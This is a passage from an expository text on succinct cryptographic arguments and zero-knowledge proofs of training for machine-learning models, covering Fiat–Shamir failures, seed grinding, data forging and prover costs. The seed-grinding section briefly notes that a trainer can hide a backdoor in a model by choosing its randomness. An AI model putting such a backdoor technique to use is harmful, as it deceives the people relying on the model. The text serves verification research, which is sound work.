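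The string itself is too long to send. Nor can the verifier simply ask for three bits of it, because a dishonest prover could make up each bit after hearing the question. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved both problems with a Merkle tree:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends its description.
2. The prover writes out the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends the random places it wants to read.
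4. The prover sends the bits at those places, each with the hashes that connect it to the root.

The verifier checks the hashes and then applies the PCP test to the bits. The root fixes the string before the prover learns the questions, unless the prover can find two inputs with the same hash. Such inputs exist, and a prover with unlimited power could find them, so Kilian's protocol is an argument rather than a proof.

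Suppose the string has 2⁵⁰ bits, about a quadrillion, and each reading of three bits exposes a false claim with probability 1/2. To reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 2⁻¹²⁸, the verifier takes 128 readings, or 384 bits. Each bit comes with 50 hashes of 32 bytes, so the prover's answer takes up about 614 kilobytes. A string a thousand times longer would make the answer only a fifth larger.

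### From four messages to one

Everyone can agree on a hash function in advance, and after that Kilian's verifier sends only random numbers. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to make digital signatures by replacing a verifier's random message with a hash of the messages so far. Silvio Micali applied this Fiat–Shamir transformation to Kilian's protocol in 1994. The prover hashes the claim and the root to determine which places to open, then sends the root and the opened places in a single message. Any reader can recompute the hash to check that the prover opened the right places.

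A cheating prover cannot choose the questions, because changing any bit of the string changes the root and produces new, unpredictable questions. But it can try as many strings as it likes. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is small enough in an interactive protocol, where the prover gets one attempt. In a non-interactive protocol, the prover can discard every root whose questions it would fail, and after about a trillion attempts one will probably pass. In the toy field of 97 elements, about a hundred attempts would be enough. Non-interactive systems therefore aim for much smaller errors, such as 2⁻¹²⁸.

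Micali proved his construction sound in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that the parties can only query. A real hash function is a short public program, so a prover can also use its code, which the model doesn't account for.

### SNARGs, SNARKs and their setup

A succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, is a single short message with computational soundness. A succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or SNARK, also has knowledge soundness, which guarantees that the prover has a witness, whereas ordinary soundness guarantees only that one exists. Having a witness means that an efficient procedure with full access to a successful prover could extract it.

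The difference matters for claims about committed data. There are far more possible datasets than 256-bit roots, so a huge number of datasets share any given root. The claim "some dataset with this root leads to these weights" could therefore be true because of a dataset nobody has seen. To produce a SNARK for this claim, the company must hold such a dataset.

Designers who wanted to avoid random oracles turned to knowledge assumptions. One such assumption is that a party who receives two numbers *g* and *h* and returns *gᶻ* and *hᶻ* must have known *z*. Assumptions like this are hard to test because they are about how an attacker arrives at a result.

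One such assumption involves learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret list of numbers *s* from a matrix *A* and the list *b* = *As* + *e*, where *e* consists of small errors and the arithmetic is modulo *q*. Several SNARKs assume that nobody can produce such a pair *A*, *b* without first choosing *s*. *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (2025) gives a quantum method for producing one without choosing *s* first. That LWE itself is hard to solve remains a standard assumption, and many cryptographers expect it to hold against quantum computers. Quantum computers would break the elliptic-curve cryptography used in many current SNARKs. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* announces a version of the proof system Jolt that replaces elliptic curves with lattice problems, a family that includes LWE, and has proofs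 under 100 kilobytes.

Many SNARKs also need public parameters that hide a secret. In one common design, the verifier checks equations between polynomials at a single point *s*, which the parameters contain only in scrambled form. A prover who knew *s* could pass the check with a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at *s*. Whoever generates the parameters must therefore delete *s*, and everyone else has to trust that they did, so this step is called a trusted setup. Projects often divide the job among many people, so that *s* stays unknown if at least one of them deletes their share. Micali's construction needs only a public hash function, so it doesn't require a trusted setup.

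A company that trains a model after the parameters are public can choose its claim based on them. Soundness against such provers is called adaptive, and Kalai's definition of non-interactive delegation requires it. Some theoretical constructions offer only non-adaptive soundness, a weaker guarantee that covers only false claims fixed before the prover sees the parameters.

### How Fiat–Shamir can fail

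The Fiat–Shamir transformation does not always preserve soundness. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2003) presents identification schemes that are secure with a live verifier but become insecure signature schemes after the transformation, whatever hash function it uses.

*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) illustrates such failures with a toy protocol. In simplified form, the prover fixes a program *C*, commits to a value *w*, receives a random challenge and then reveals both *C* and *w*. The verifier accepts if *C*(*w*) equals either the claimed result or the challenge. The second condition is harmless with a live verifier, because a program fixed in advance cannot predict a random challenge. After the transformation, the challenge is a hash of the commitment to *w*. The prover can therefore write a program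 that takes *w*, forms the commitment and hashes it. This program's output equals the challenge, so the verifier accepts any claimed result.

Nobody would put such a clause into a real protocol, but in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a related attack on a standard design. The design combines the layered-circuit protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR) with a commitment to the prover's private values. For every hash function, they construct a circuit for which the prover can make the verifier accept a false statement. The circuit computes the hash function, as the program in the toy protocol does.

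Experts disagreed about how much this matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security specialist Schneier found the result exciting as theory but expected no practical break, because the circumstances were highly contrived. Arnon and Yogev called it particularly alarming because blockchain networks rely on systems of this type. The attack requires the cheater to choose the circuit, so a verifier who insists on a plain, published circuit is much safer than one who accepts whatever the prover supplies. But a company that wrote its own training program would be supplying the circuit.

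Khovratovich and colleagues suggested restricting circuits so that they cannot compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because designers make hash functions simple and build proof systems for large circuits. They instead add a puzzle, which the prover gets by hashing the messages so far. The prover solves it, then hashes the messages together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit can perform, so the circuit cannot predict the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and checks it quickly. Arnon and Yogev prove their version secure in a model where circuits can also query the random oracle. The proof covers protocols with three messages, and they leave longer ones such as sum-check to future work.

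Programmers can also break the transformation by leaving a value out of the hash. Suppose the last check is 5 + 10*v* = 0 modulo 97, where the prover supplies *v*, and the 5 and 10 come from the challenges. If the hash covers *v*, changing *v* changes the challenges. Otherwise, the prover can compute the challenges first and then set *v* = 48, which passes because 5 + 480 = 485, a multiple of 97.

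OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes errors of this type in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. An attacker could have used these errors to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers fixed each one with a line or two of code between October 2025 and March 2026. OtterSec attributes the recurrence partly to academic papers, which describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to programmers, and partly to tests that run only an honest prover. *SoK* (2024), a survey of weaknesses in SNARKs, had warned against hashing only part of the transcript. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) drafts a common specification for the procedure.

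### Where Fiat–Shamir provably works

The counterexamples rule out a general soundness theorem, but the transformation can still be proved sound for particular protocols. Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang proved this for GKR itself under standard assumptions. The later attack does not contradict their result, because it applies to an argument that adds a commitment to GKR.

In a proof in the strict sense, each false message has only a few lucky challenges. For the false total of 15, the message 9*X* + 3 has only one, 0. The transformation is then safe if nobody can find a false message that hashes to one of its own lucky challenges, and cryptographers have built hash functions with this property from LWE. This reasoning fails for Kilian's argument because many different strings share the same root, so almost any set of questions may be lucky for one of them.

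Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, note that some commitment schemes make Micali's construction unsound with every hash function. They prove the construction sound with an explicit hash function if the commitment fixes a short digest of the PCP that even a prover with unlimited computing power could not change, although such commitments currently need strong assumptions. Ganesh and Weiss (2026), in *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs*, prove the Fiat–Shamir transformation secure for a class of protocols with several rounds. For arguments in general, however, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that the transformation can fail even when the cheating prover is restricted to very shallow circuits.

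Hash functions with such proofs are often too slow for practical use. According to Arnon and Yogev, nearly all deployed SNARKs use an ordinary hash function and rely on the assumption that soundness in the random oracle model carries over to it.

### Two provers who cannot signal

Another route to certificates starts with two provers who cannot communicate. The verifier asks each prover one question and compares the answers. Because neither knows the other's question, it is very hard for them to keep false answers consistent. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work grows only as a power of log *T*. However, a client who rents computing power has no good way to stop two providers from communicating.

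In 1999 Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel proposed a method that needs only one prover. In the version Kalai describes, the verifier encrypts the two questions under different keys, using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The prover computes both encrypted answers without learning the questions, and the verifier decrypts and compares them.

Encrypting the questions guarantees less than keeping the provers in separate rooms, because it ensures only that each answer carries no information about the other question. Suppose questions and answers are single bits, and the verifier wants equal answers unless both questions are 1, when the answers must differ. Provers in separate rooms can satisfy at most three of the four possible pairs of questions. A joint strategy can satisfy all four by tossing a coin for the first answer, then copying it for the second, or flipping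 it if both questions are 1. Each answer on its own is still a fair coin toss, so it reveals nothing about the other question. Physicists call such strategies no-signalling and study them in connection with quantum entanglement. In 2016 Dodis and colleagues used one to construct a case in which the encrypted method is unsound.

In *How to Delegate Computations*, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013) proved that the method is secure if the original multi-prover proof withstands all no-signalling strategies, and they built such proofs for every deterministic computation. The prover runs in time polynomial in the length of the computation, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. They assume secure private information retrieval, which lets a client fetch a database record without the operator learning which one.

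The verifier needs secret keys to read the answers, so only a designated verifier, such as an auditor, can check the certificate. In 2018 Kalai still listed publicly verifiable certificates under standard assumptions as an open problem. A later paper by Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, combined with the no-signalling technique, solved it for deterministic computations. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) obtains such certificates from LWE and makes it hard to find two different valid proofs of the same statement.

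Training on public data with a published random seed is a deterministic computation. Claims about secret data or weights are harder, because they are claims that a suitable witness exists. They belong to the class NP, for which no SNARG is known under standard assumptions alone. In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed that the usual security proof, which uses the cheating prover as a black box, cannot establish adaptive soundness for NP from standard assumptions. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) finds similar barriers for non-adaptive soundness when the public parameters are shorter than the witness.

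Two other 2026 papers add unusual assumptions to LWE. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) uses a conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers and avoids the barrier by looking inside the cheating prover. Its scheme is non-adaptive. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) assumes, among other things, that a weak formal theory cannot prove certain theorems.

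### From an accepted proof to a true statement

When a program reports that a proof has verified, the statement is true only if several other things are in order:

- The verifier checked the intended statement, with the published commitments, program and output.
- The circuit includes every necessary condition. If its author splits a number into bits but forgets the condition *b*² = *b*, a prover can use "bits" such as 5 and still produce a valid proof of the wrong thing.
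- The soundness theorem is correct. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* recounts how Google's Gemini found an error that people had missed in a paper first titled "SNARGs for NP from LWE". *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) reduces this risk with computer-checked proofs, but only for the interactive protocol.
- Nobody can break the hash function or the other hard problems on which the system relies.
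- The Fiat–Shamir transformation is safe for this protocol, circuit and hash function, and the hash covers the whole claim and all earlier messages.
- Nobody kept a secret from the setup.
- The verifier's software and parameters are correct. Rekt News' *Default Settings* attributes an exploit of the blockchain project FoomCash in early 2026 to one skipped command, which left its verifier broken from the first day. To find errors in similar software, Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026), in *Introducing zkvmBlast*, run the same program through many proof systems and a reference simulator and look for disagreements.

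## What a proof of training states

A proof of training concerns an equation:

θ = Train(*S*, *D*, θ₀, seed)

The left side gives the weights of the finished model. The right side contains the training specification *S*, the dataset *D*, the starting weights θ₀, and the seed from which the program derives its random choices. Train applies the step function *f* to one batch after another, for the number of steps set in *S*.

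The verifier need not see most of these values. The company publishes commitments to the weights and the data, and proves that it holds values that match the commitments and satisfy the equation. Cryptographers write such a claim as a relation, a set of pairs that each consist of a public statement and a private witness. For models made of decision trees, *ZKBoost* uses the relation

*R* = { ((*c*_M, *c*_D), (*M*, *D*, *r*, ρ)) : *c*_M = Com(*M*; *r*), *c*_D = Com(*D*; ρ), *M* = Train(*D*) }

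The two commitments are public. The witness consists of the model *M*, the data *D*, and the random strings *r* and ρ, which hide the committed values.

Designers differ on what to make public. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving that training protected people's privacy, makes the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and numerical precision public. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes keeping even the specification secret. Before the run, the trainer would publish a single hash that combines the hash of the specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. This protects trade secrets, but an outsider learns only that the weights come from some specification that the public checking program accepts.

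### What the statement has to fix

If the statement leaves out something that affects the weights, the prover can choose it freely, perhaps differently at every step.

| Part | What a prover could do if the statement left it open |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Train on other data, or on different data in each step |
| Order of the data | Put harmless records in a harmful order |
| Starting weights | Begin with a model already trained on undisclosed data |
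| Seed | Steer the random choices |
| Architecture, loss and update rule | Train a different kind of model, or for a different goal |
| Number of steps | Stop at a convenient moment, or never start |
| Optimiser state | Invent a record of past changes that pushes the weights in any direction |
| Arithmetic | Choose among several "correct" results |

The number of steps matters because with zero steps Train returns θ₀, so any weights satisfy the equation.

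The order of the data affects training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) recounts a finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that the order alone can slow or stop learning, and can even teach a model behaviour that is absent from the dataset. The statement therefore needs both a commitment to the set of records and a rule that assigns records to batches.

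### A formal definition

In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined a proof of training by three algorithms:

- Commit(data, rand) returns a commitment σ to the data and the randomness.
- Prove(data, rand) returns the model, a commitment σ′ to the model, and a proof π.
- Verify(σ, σ′, π) returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

The paper calls completeness "correctness". Soundness means that any efficient cheater who starts from σ has at most a negligible probability of getting Verify to accept a model other than the one the training algorithm produces from that data and randomness. The scheme is zero-knowledge if a program without access to the data or the model can produce imitations of σ, σ′ and π that nobody can efficiently distinguish from real ones.

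Garg and colleagues also require the proof to be shorter than the training time *T*, the prover to run in time of order *T* log *T*, and the verifier to run in time of order *T* at most. The theory of delegation sets a stricter limit on the verifier. They accept larger proofs and slower checking in return for a faster prover.

Garg and colleagues' soundness condition assumes that the trainer computed the commitment σ honestly from existing data and randomness, so it doesn't cover a trainer who publishes a commitment without holding any data behind it. *ZKBoost* and *VeriDP* instead require knowledge soundness, which means a successful prover must possess a witness. Neither condition restricts how the trainer chose the data. Garg and colleagues mention letting the verifier generate the randomness as a simple precaution.

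Some systems use the name "proof of training" for a different statement. In *zkLLMPoT*, the public part consists of an architecture, an objective, a set of text sequences, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value *v*. The proof shows that the committed weights attain *v* on those sequences. Weights from any source could satisfy this, including stolen ones, so it is an outcome proof. Garg and colleagues criticise an earlier proof for linear regression on similar grounds, since it certified only that the final model fitted the data well. Rules about fairness or privacy often concern the training process, and a good fit does not show that the trainer followed them.

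### One training step in whole numbers

Consider a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *y* as *wx*. If the loss is half the squared error, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

*w*′ = *w* − η(*wx* − *y*)*x*

Let *w* = 0.50, *x* = 1.23, *y* = 3.00 and η = 0.10. The prediction is 0.615, the error is −2.385, and the gradient is −2.385 × 1.23 = −2.93355. The exact new weight is 0.50 + 0.293355 = 0.793355.

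A finite field has no decimals, so the prover stores every number as a whole number of hundredths: 50, 123, 300 and 10. This is fixed-point arithmetic at scale 100. Garg and colleagues use powers of two instead and store *a* as *a* · 2ᵐ, with the upper half of the field standing for negative numbers. Addition works as usual, but each multiplication also multiplies the scales. The product *wx* comes out in ten-thousandths, and the whole update in hundred-millionths. After bringing all terms to that scale, the prover gets

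50 · 10⁶ − 10 · (50 · 123 − 300 · 100) · 123 = 79,335,500

To return to hundredths, the prover has to divide by a million and drop the remainder. Division in a finite field can't do this, because it always comes out exactly and yields an unrelated field element. The prover therefore supplies the quotient and the remainder, and proves that

79,335,500 = 79 · 10⁶ + 335,500

with a range check that the remainder lies between 0 and 999,999. The proved weight is 79 hundredths, or 0.79.

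Without the range check, the prover could claim any new weight and choose a remainder that balances the equation. A weight of 0.12, for example, would pass with a remainder of 67,335,500.

*ZKBoost* points out that a range check on the remainder alone is not enough either, because numbers in a finite field wrap around. Suppose the task is to divide 57 by 10 in the field of 97 elements. The right answer is 5 with remainder 7, but 15 with remainder 4 also passes the check, since 10 × 15 + 4 = 154, which equals 57 modulo 97. A second range check, which limits the quotient to at most 9, excludes this answer. *ZKBoost* applies range checks to every intermediate value that the prover commits to. It also guards against a related trick, flipping the sign of a number, which could let the prover present a poor split in a decision tree as the best one, or switch a ReLU on or off in a neural network.

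The result also depends on when and how the program rounds. If it rounds down to hundredths after every multiplication, the prediction becomes 0.61, the error −2.39, the gradient −2.94 and the change −0.30, so the new weight is 0.80. Garg and colleagues' protocol rounds up or down at random, so that 1.1 becomes 2 one time in ten. Applied to 79,335,500, this method would give 0.80 about a third of the time. Training has a single correct result only after the specification has settled such questions. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give different results on different hardware, as *ZKBoost* notes, and the verifier then has no unique run to check against.

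### From one weight to a network

In a network, the prediction and the gradient pass through many layers. Take a layer with inputs *X* and weights *W*, which computes *Z* = *XW* and then *A* = ReLU(*Z*). Training works backwards from the loss by a procedure called backpropagation. It receives *G*_A, which records how the loss would change with each entry of *A*, and computes three more matrices:

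- *G*_Z, which equals *G*_A where *Z* is positive and is 0 elsewhere
- *G*_W = *X*ᵀ*G*_Z, the gradient for the layer's own weights
- *G*_X = *G*_Z*W*ᵀ, which goes to the layer before

(The raised ᵀ swaps rows and columns.) A training step thus takes about three matrix products per layer, one forward and two backward, and sum-check handles all three. The prover has already shown which entries of *Z* are positive in proving the forward pass, and it can reuse those sign bits in the backward pass. It must also keep *X* and *Z* in the witness, because the backward pass uses them.

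The optimiser adds operations that are harder to express in a field. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. Apart from a correction in early steps, its rule is

*m*′ = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
*v*′ = β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²
*w*′ = *w* − η*m*′ / (√*v*′ + ε)

The averages need only multiplication, addition and rounding. For the square root, the prover can supply the answer and prove that it is correct. For example, the square root of 860, rounded down, is 29, because 29² = 841 is at most 860 and 30² = 900 is more than 860. The division uses a quotient, a remainder and range checks, as in the last example.

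Each step must also pass *m* and *v* to the next, so the state of the run contains three numbers per weight. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* therefore includes the optimiser's states in the witness. Its soundness claim is that a prover who skips or reorders updates, changes a setting such as the learning rate, or swaps in a record from outside the permitted data will violate a constraint.

### One proof for the whole run

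The finished models that *ZKBoost* certifies still contain every tree added during training, so *ZKBoost* can start from the finished model and check all the trees in parallel, without repeating the training. But gradient descent overwrites the weights at each step, so the prover has to supply the intermediate weights and show that each set follows from the one before.

The prover could produce a separate proof for each training step, and the verifier would check that each proof starts from the commitment with which the previous one ended. A run of 100,000 steps would then require 100,000 checks. In 2008 Paul Valiant proposed incrementally verifiable computation, which requires only one check. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) defines this as a long computation in which a party has, after every step, a short proof that the current state is correct and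 can update that proof to cover the next step.

One way to build this is recursive composition. Checking a succinct proof is itself a short computation, so a circuit can contain it. The proof for step *t* then establishes two things:

1. The prover has a proof for step *t* − 1 that the verifier would accept.
2. One application of *f* leads from the state after step *t* − 1 to the state after step *t*.

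Each proof shows that the one before it is valid, in a chain that goes back to the starting weights, so the verifier checks only the last one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) combines proofs based on the layered-circuit protocol in this way. The size of the final proof and the time to check it don't depend on the number of training steps, and the trainer doesn't have to fix that number in advance.

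The proofs must carry forward the weights, the optimiser state and any values that have to stay fixed throughout training. In *VeriDP*, these fixed values include the Merkle root of the dataset and the commitment to the starting weights. Every record in a batch comes with a Merkle proof against that root. If the root could change between steps, the prover could use approved data for most of the run and other data for a few decisive steps, and every proof in the chain would still be valid.

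Putting a whole verifier into every step's circuit is expensive. Folding reduces the cost by merging claims before anyone checks them. Vark and Zhang (2024), in *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input*, describe the method of Nova, the system that popularised it, as taking a random linear combination of several sets of constraints. A small example uses the claims 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 6 = 30:

- The prover commits to the cross term 3 × 6 + 5 × 4 = 38.
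- The verifier picks a random number, say 10.
- The two left factors combine to 3 + 10 · 5 = 53, the right factors to 4 + 10 · 6 = 64, and the results to 12 + 10 · 38 + 100 · 30 = 3,392.

Checking a single multiplication, 53 × 64 = 3,392, now confirms both claims. If the prover had claimed that 5 × 6 = 31, the error would have gone undetected for at most two choices of the random number, whatever cross term the prover committed to. The merged claim has the same form as the originals (plus a term for the cross products), so the prover can fold in the next step's claims and prove only the final merged claim.

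Recursion has a security drawback. If the step proofs use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a circuit that checks one of them must compute the hash function that generated that proof's challenges. Khovratovich and colleagues suggested forbidding such circuits after their attack on Fiat–Shamir, which would rule out this kind of recursion.

### Choosing among runs

A trainer could run the same specification with a thousand different seeds and publish only the model that gives the answers it prefers. The equation holds for that model, so the proof is valid, but it contains no record of the other 999 runs. Anyone who can afford about a thousand runs could therefore obtain a flaw that appears by chance in one run out of a thousand. Few could afford that many for the largest models, but a trainer may be able to drop unpromising runs early. A trainer can even hide a backdoor in a model by choosing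 the randomness deliberately.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues call this seed grinding, and for their purpose it is fatal. *VeriDP* proves that a trainer followed differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one person. A trainer who keeps trying seeds until the noise is small has weakened the protection, although every step obeys the rules. In *VeriDP* the trainer first commits to a random value *k*. The program then computes the seed as

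*k* ⊕ *H*(Com(*k*) ‖ context)

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them. The context consists of an identifier for the run, the step, the batch and the dataset's Merkle root. After publishing Com(*k*), the trainer can't change the seed.

Before publishing it, however, the trainer can try as many values of *k* as it likes, since anyone can compute the hash. The formula makes each seed look random but doesn't limit the number of attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains and suggest three further measures: logging the commitment publicly before training, mixing in outside randomness such as the hash of a blockchain block, and allowing one proof per run identifier. The outside randomness helps most if it appears only after the commitment, because the trainer then gets a single draw. The trainer could still register a hundred runs and abandon ninety-nine.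 To notice this, an auditor would need a register that also lists abandoned runs.

The same problem arises with data. A trainer can add or remove some documents, train again, compare the results and commit only to the dataset that worked best. It can also stop at whichever checkpoint it prefers, because with Abbaszadeh and colleagues' method each checkpoint has its own valid proof. Stopping when a test score peaks is common and usually harmless. If the choice of checkpoint matters to a verifier, the specification has to include the stopping rule from the start.

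### Starting weights that already contain training

A company could train a model on pirated books, commit to the resulting weights as θ₀, run ten more steps on public-domain texts, and prove only those ten steps. In *VeriDP*, the first proof in the chain shows that the commitment to θ₀ opens correctly and that θ₀ has the declared form, such as having the right number of weights, all within certain bounds. Weights already trained on the pirated books would meet these conditions.

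*Proof-of-Learning*, by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, describes a method in which the verifier recomputes steps from a training log. The verifier also uses a statistical test to check whether the starting weights follow the random distribution they should have. In the paper's experiments, weights failed this test after fewer than ten updates. But the result depends only on how often each value occurs, not on which weight has which value, so someone could draw the right set of random numbers and arrange them to carry information without failing the test.

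A stricter solution is to generate θ₀ from the seed inside the proof. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ sets of starting weights, whereas a billion 16-bit weights can take 2 to the power of 16 billion values, so a trainer has practically no chance of finding a seed that produces its secretly trained model.

This doesn't help with fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. The proof then covers only the fine-tuning, and the verifier needs separate evidence about the starting model. For the related case of training a small model on a large model's outputs, Garg and colleagues suggest that the large model's provider sign those outputs, so that the trainer can prove that the training data carries valid signatures. With recursive proofs, a second company can continue training from a checkpoint whose training the first company has proved, and the final proof would cover both companies'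 work.

### Different data, same weights

The equation gives one θ for each dataset, but several datasets may give the same θ. In the one-weight example, replacing the record (1.23, 3.00) with (1.00, 3.43) gives an update of 79,300,000, and the new weight is again 0.79. A trainer who used the first record could therefore truthfully prove that training on the second takes the weight from 0.50 to 0.79.

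Thudi and colleagues introduced this problem in connection with unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a model on request. Training averages the gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Without changing the model, a company could search its training log for batches that contain the unwanted record, replace them with others that have almost the same effect, and present the altered log as evidence that it never used the record. They conclude that whether a company has unlearned a record depends only on the algorithm it ran, and recommend verifiable computation to establish which algorithm that was.

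*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested the published attacks on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. Even an honest recomputation differs slightly from the original, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order. When the attacks replaced a whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times larger than these deviations at standard precision, and 100 times larger in a coarser number format. When they replaced only one record out of 100, the error in the coarser format was sometimes no larger than the honest deviation.

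A proof of training in exact arithmetic tolerates no error, so near misses of this kind fail. An exact forgery has to match every weight, which is easy with one weight and seems very hard with millions. Suliman and colleagues show that for simple networks this means solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but few are legitimate data, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a legitimate solution may be computationally infeasible. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced a given step, and these conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that, for linear regression and networks with one layer, the set of data that would pass as a forgery shrinks in proportion to the permitted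 error. A random record is very unlikely to fall into this set unless somebody engineered the data.

None of this evidence comes from large language models. Coarse rounding could also help a forger, as it did in the one-weight example. A record that the model has already learned well contributes a tiny gradient, which may round to zero. Any other record whose gradient also rounds to zero could then replace it without changing the update.

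If a training run ends before using every record in the dataset, the trainer can replace the unused records with anything and get the same weights. Proving that a record belongs to the committed dataset therefore doesn't prove that the model was trained on it.

Forgers must be able to choose the batches or change the dataset afterwards, and designers can prevent both. *zkUnlearner* (2025) permanently commits to one dataset and makes random choices with verifiable random functions, whose output the holder of a secret key can compute and prove correct but cannot choose. *VeriDP*'s seed has a similar effect because it depends on the dataset's Merkle root. Changing even an unused record changes the root and therefore the noise in every step, so the altered dataset no longer leads to the same weights.

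### A relation between numbers and a history of events

Even with all these precautions, the proof concerns a mathematical relation. If θ equals Train(*S*, *D*, θ₀, seed), that is true whether or not anyone has run the program, and even if the company trained the model it sells in some other way. The prover must possess the witness but could have bought it. Garg and colleagues contrast this with proof-of-learning, which is meant to show that somebody spent the effort of training. Their definition sets no minimum amount of work, so the proof would be just as valid if someone found a shortcut to the same weights.

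Dates can help show when the proven computation took place. Suppose the seed includes a public random value that first appeared on 1 March, and the company publishes its commitment to the finished weights on 1 June. Nobody could have known the seed before 1 March, so for a large model, somebody almost certainly did the computation between those dates. If the company had also committed to the dataset before 1 March, it could not have made up the data to fit the result.

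The proof doesn't establish what else the company's computers did in those three months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer that produces all the commitments itself could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". They propose that an auditor attach a device to the network between the machines, record a hash of the traffic, and compare it with the run that the trainer claims. This would connect the proof to physical events, but anyone relying on it would have to trust the device.

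Claims that something never happened are harder still to prove. A proof of training can support the claim that a particular model was not trained on certain books, to the extent that forging is infeasible. The claim that a company has never trained any model on those books is harder to support because it covers every run the company ever made, including those for which it published nothing.

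## Proofs of training that have been built and what they cost

Researchers have built proofs of training for small models and for single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion weights. None of the systems below covers the pre-training of a large language model, the long first stage that turns random weights into a usable model.

### A regression on 262,144 records

Garg and colleagues tested their protocol on logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. The model multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability. The test used 262,144 records of 1,024 features each, or about 4 gigabytes of data.

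The protocol combines SNARK techniques with MPC-in-the-head, which is based on multi-party computation (MPC), where several parties compute a result from data that none of them sees in full. In a simple version, the prover splits every secret number into three random shares. For example, 42 might become 10, 80 and 49, which add up to 42 modulo 97. The prover then simulates three parties who each hold one share of every number and compute the result by exchanging messages. It commits to each party's records, and the verifier asks to see two of the three. Two shares reveal nothing about the secret. If the result is wrong, at least two of the records contradict each other, and the verifier has at least a 1/3 chance of having picked that pair. Repeating the procedure makes it very unlikely that a false result passes.

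The part of the work that depends on the data but not on the model took the prover close to an hour and the verifier a few seconds. The part that depends on the model took the prover less than ten minutes and the verifier less than half a minute. The prover can process the computation as a stream, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole circuit. The drawback is that the proof is long, about 350 megabytes according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

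### Two ways to handle ten million weights

In the layered-circuit protocol, the prover works backwards through the computation, one layer at a time. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, found a way around this order. For every number *z* that enters a ReLU, their prover commits to the absolute value *z*′ and a bit *s*, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then describe the forward and backward passes:

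- *z* = *z*′(2*s* − 1)
- *a* = *z*′*s*, where *a* is the output
- *g*_z = *g*_a*s*, where *g*_a and *g*_z are the gradients after and before the ReLU

For *z* = −3, the prover commits to *z*′ = 3 and *s* = 0, so the output and the gradient *g*_z are both 0. The verifier combines the three equations with a random number and checks them all at once.

Because these commitments connect each layer to the next, the prover can handle the layers in any order. It stacks matrices of the same shape from different layers and training steps and proves all their products with one sum-check.

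Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used 64 images per step and one Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) common in data centres. Proving everything in sequence took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within each step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and also stacking 16 steps reduced it to 0.84 seconds. Larger stacks saved no more time because the GPU ran out of memory, but they made the proofs smaller. With 1,024 steps in a stack, the commitments shrank from 270 to 8.7 kilobytes per step, a factor of 31. The expected factor is 32, because the size of the commitments grows with the square root of the amount of data.

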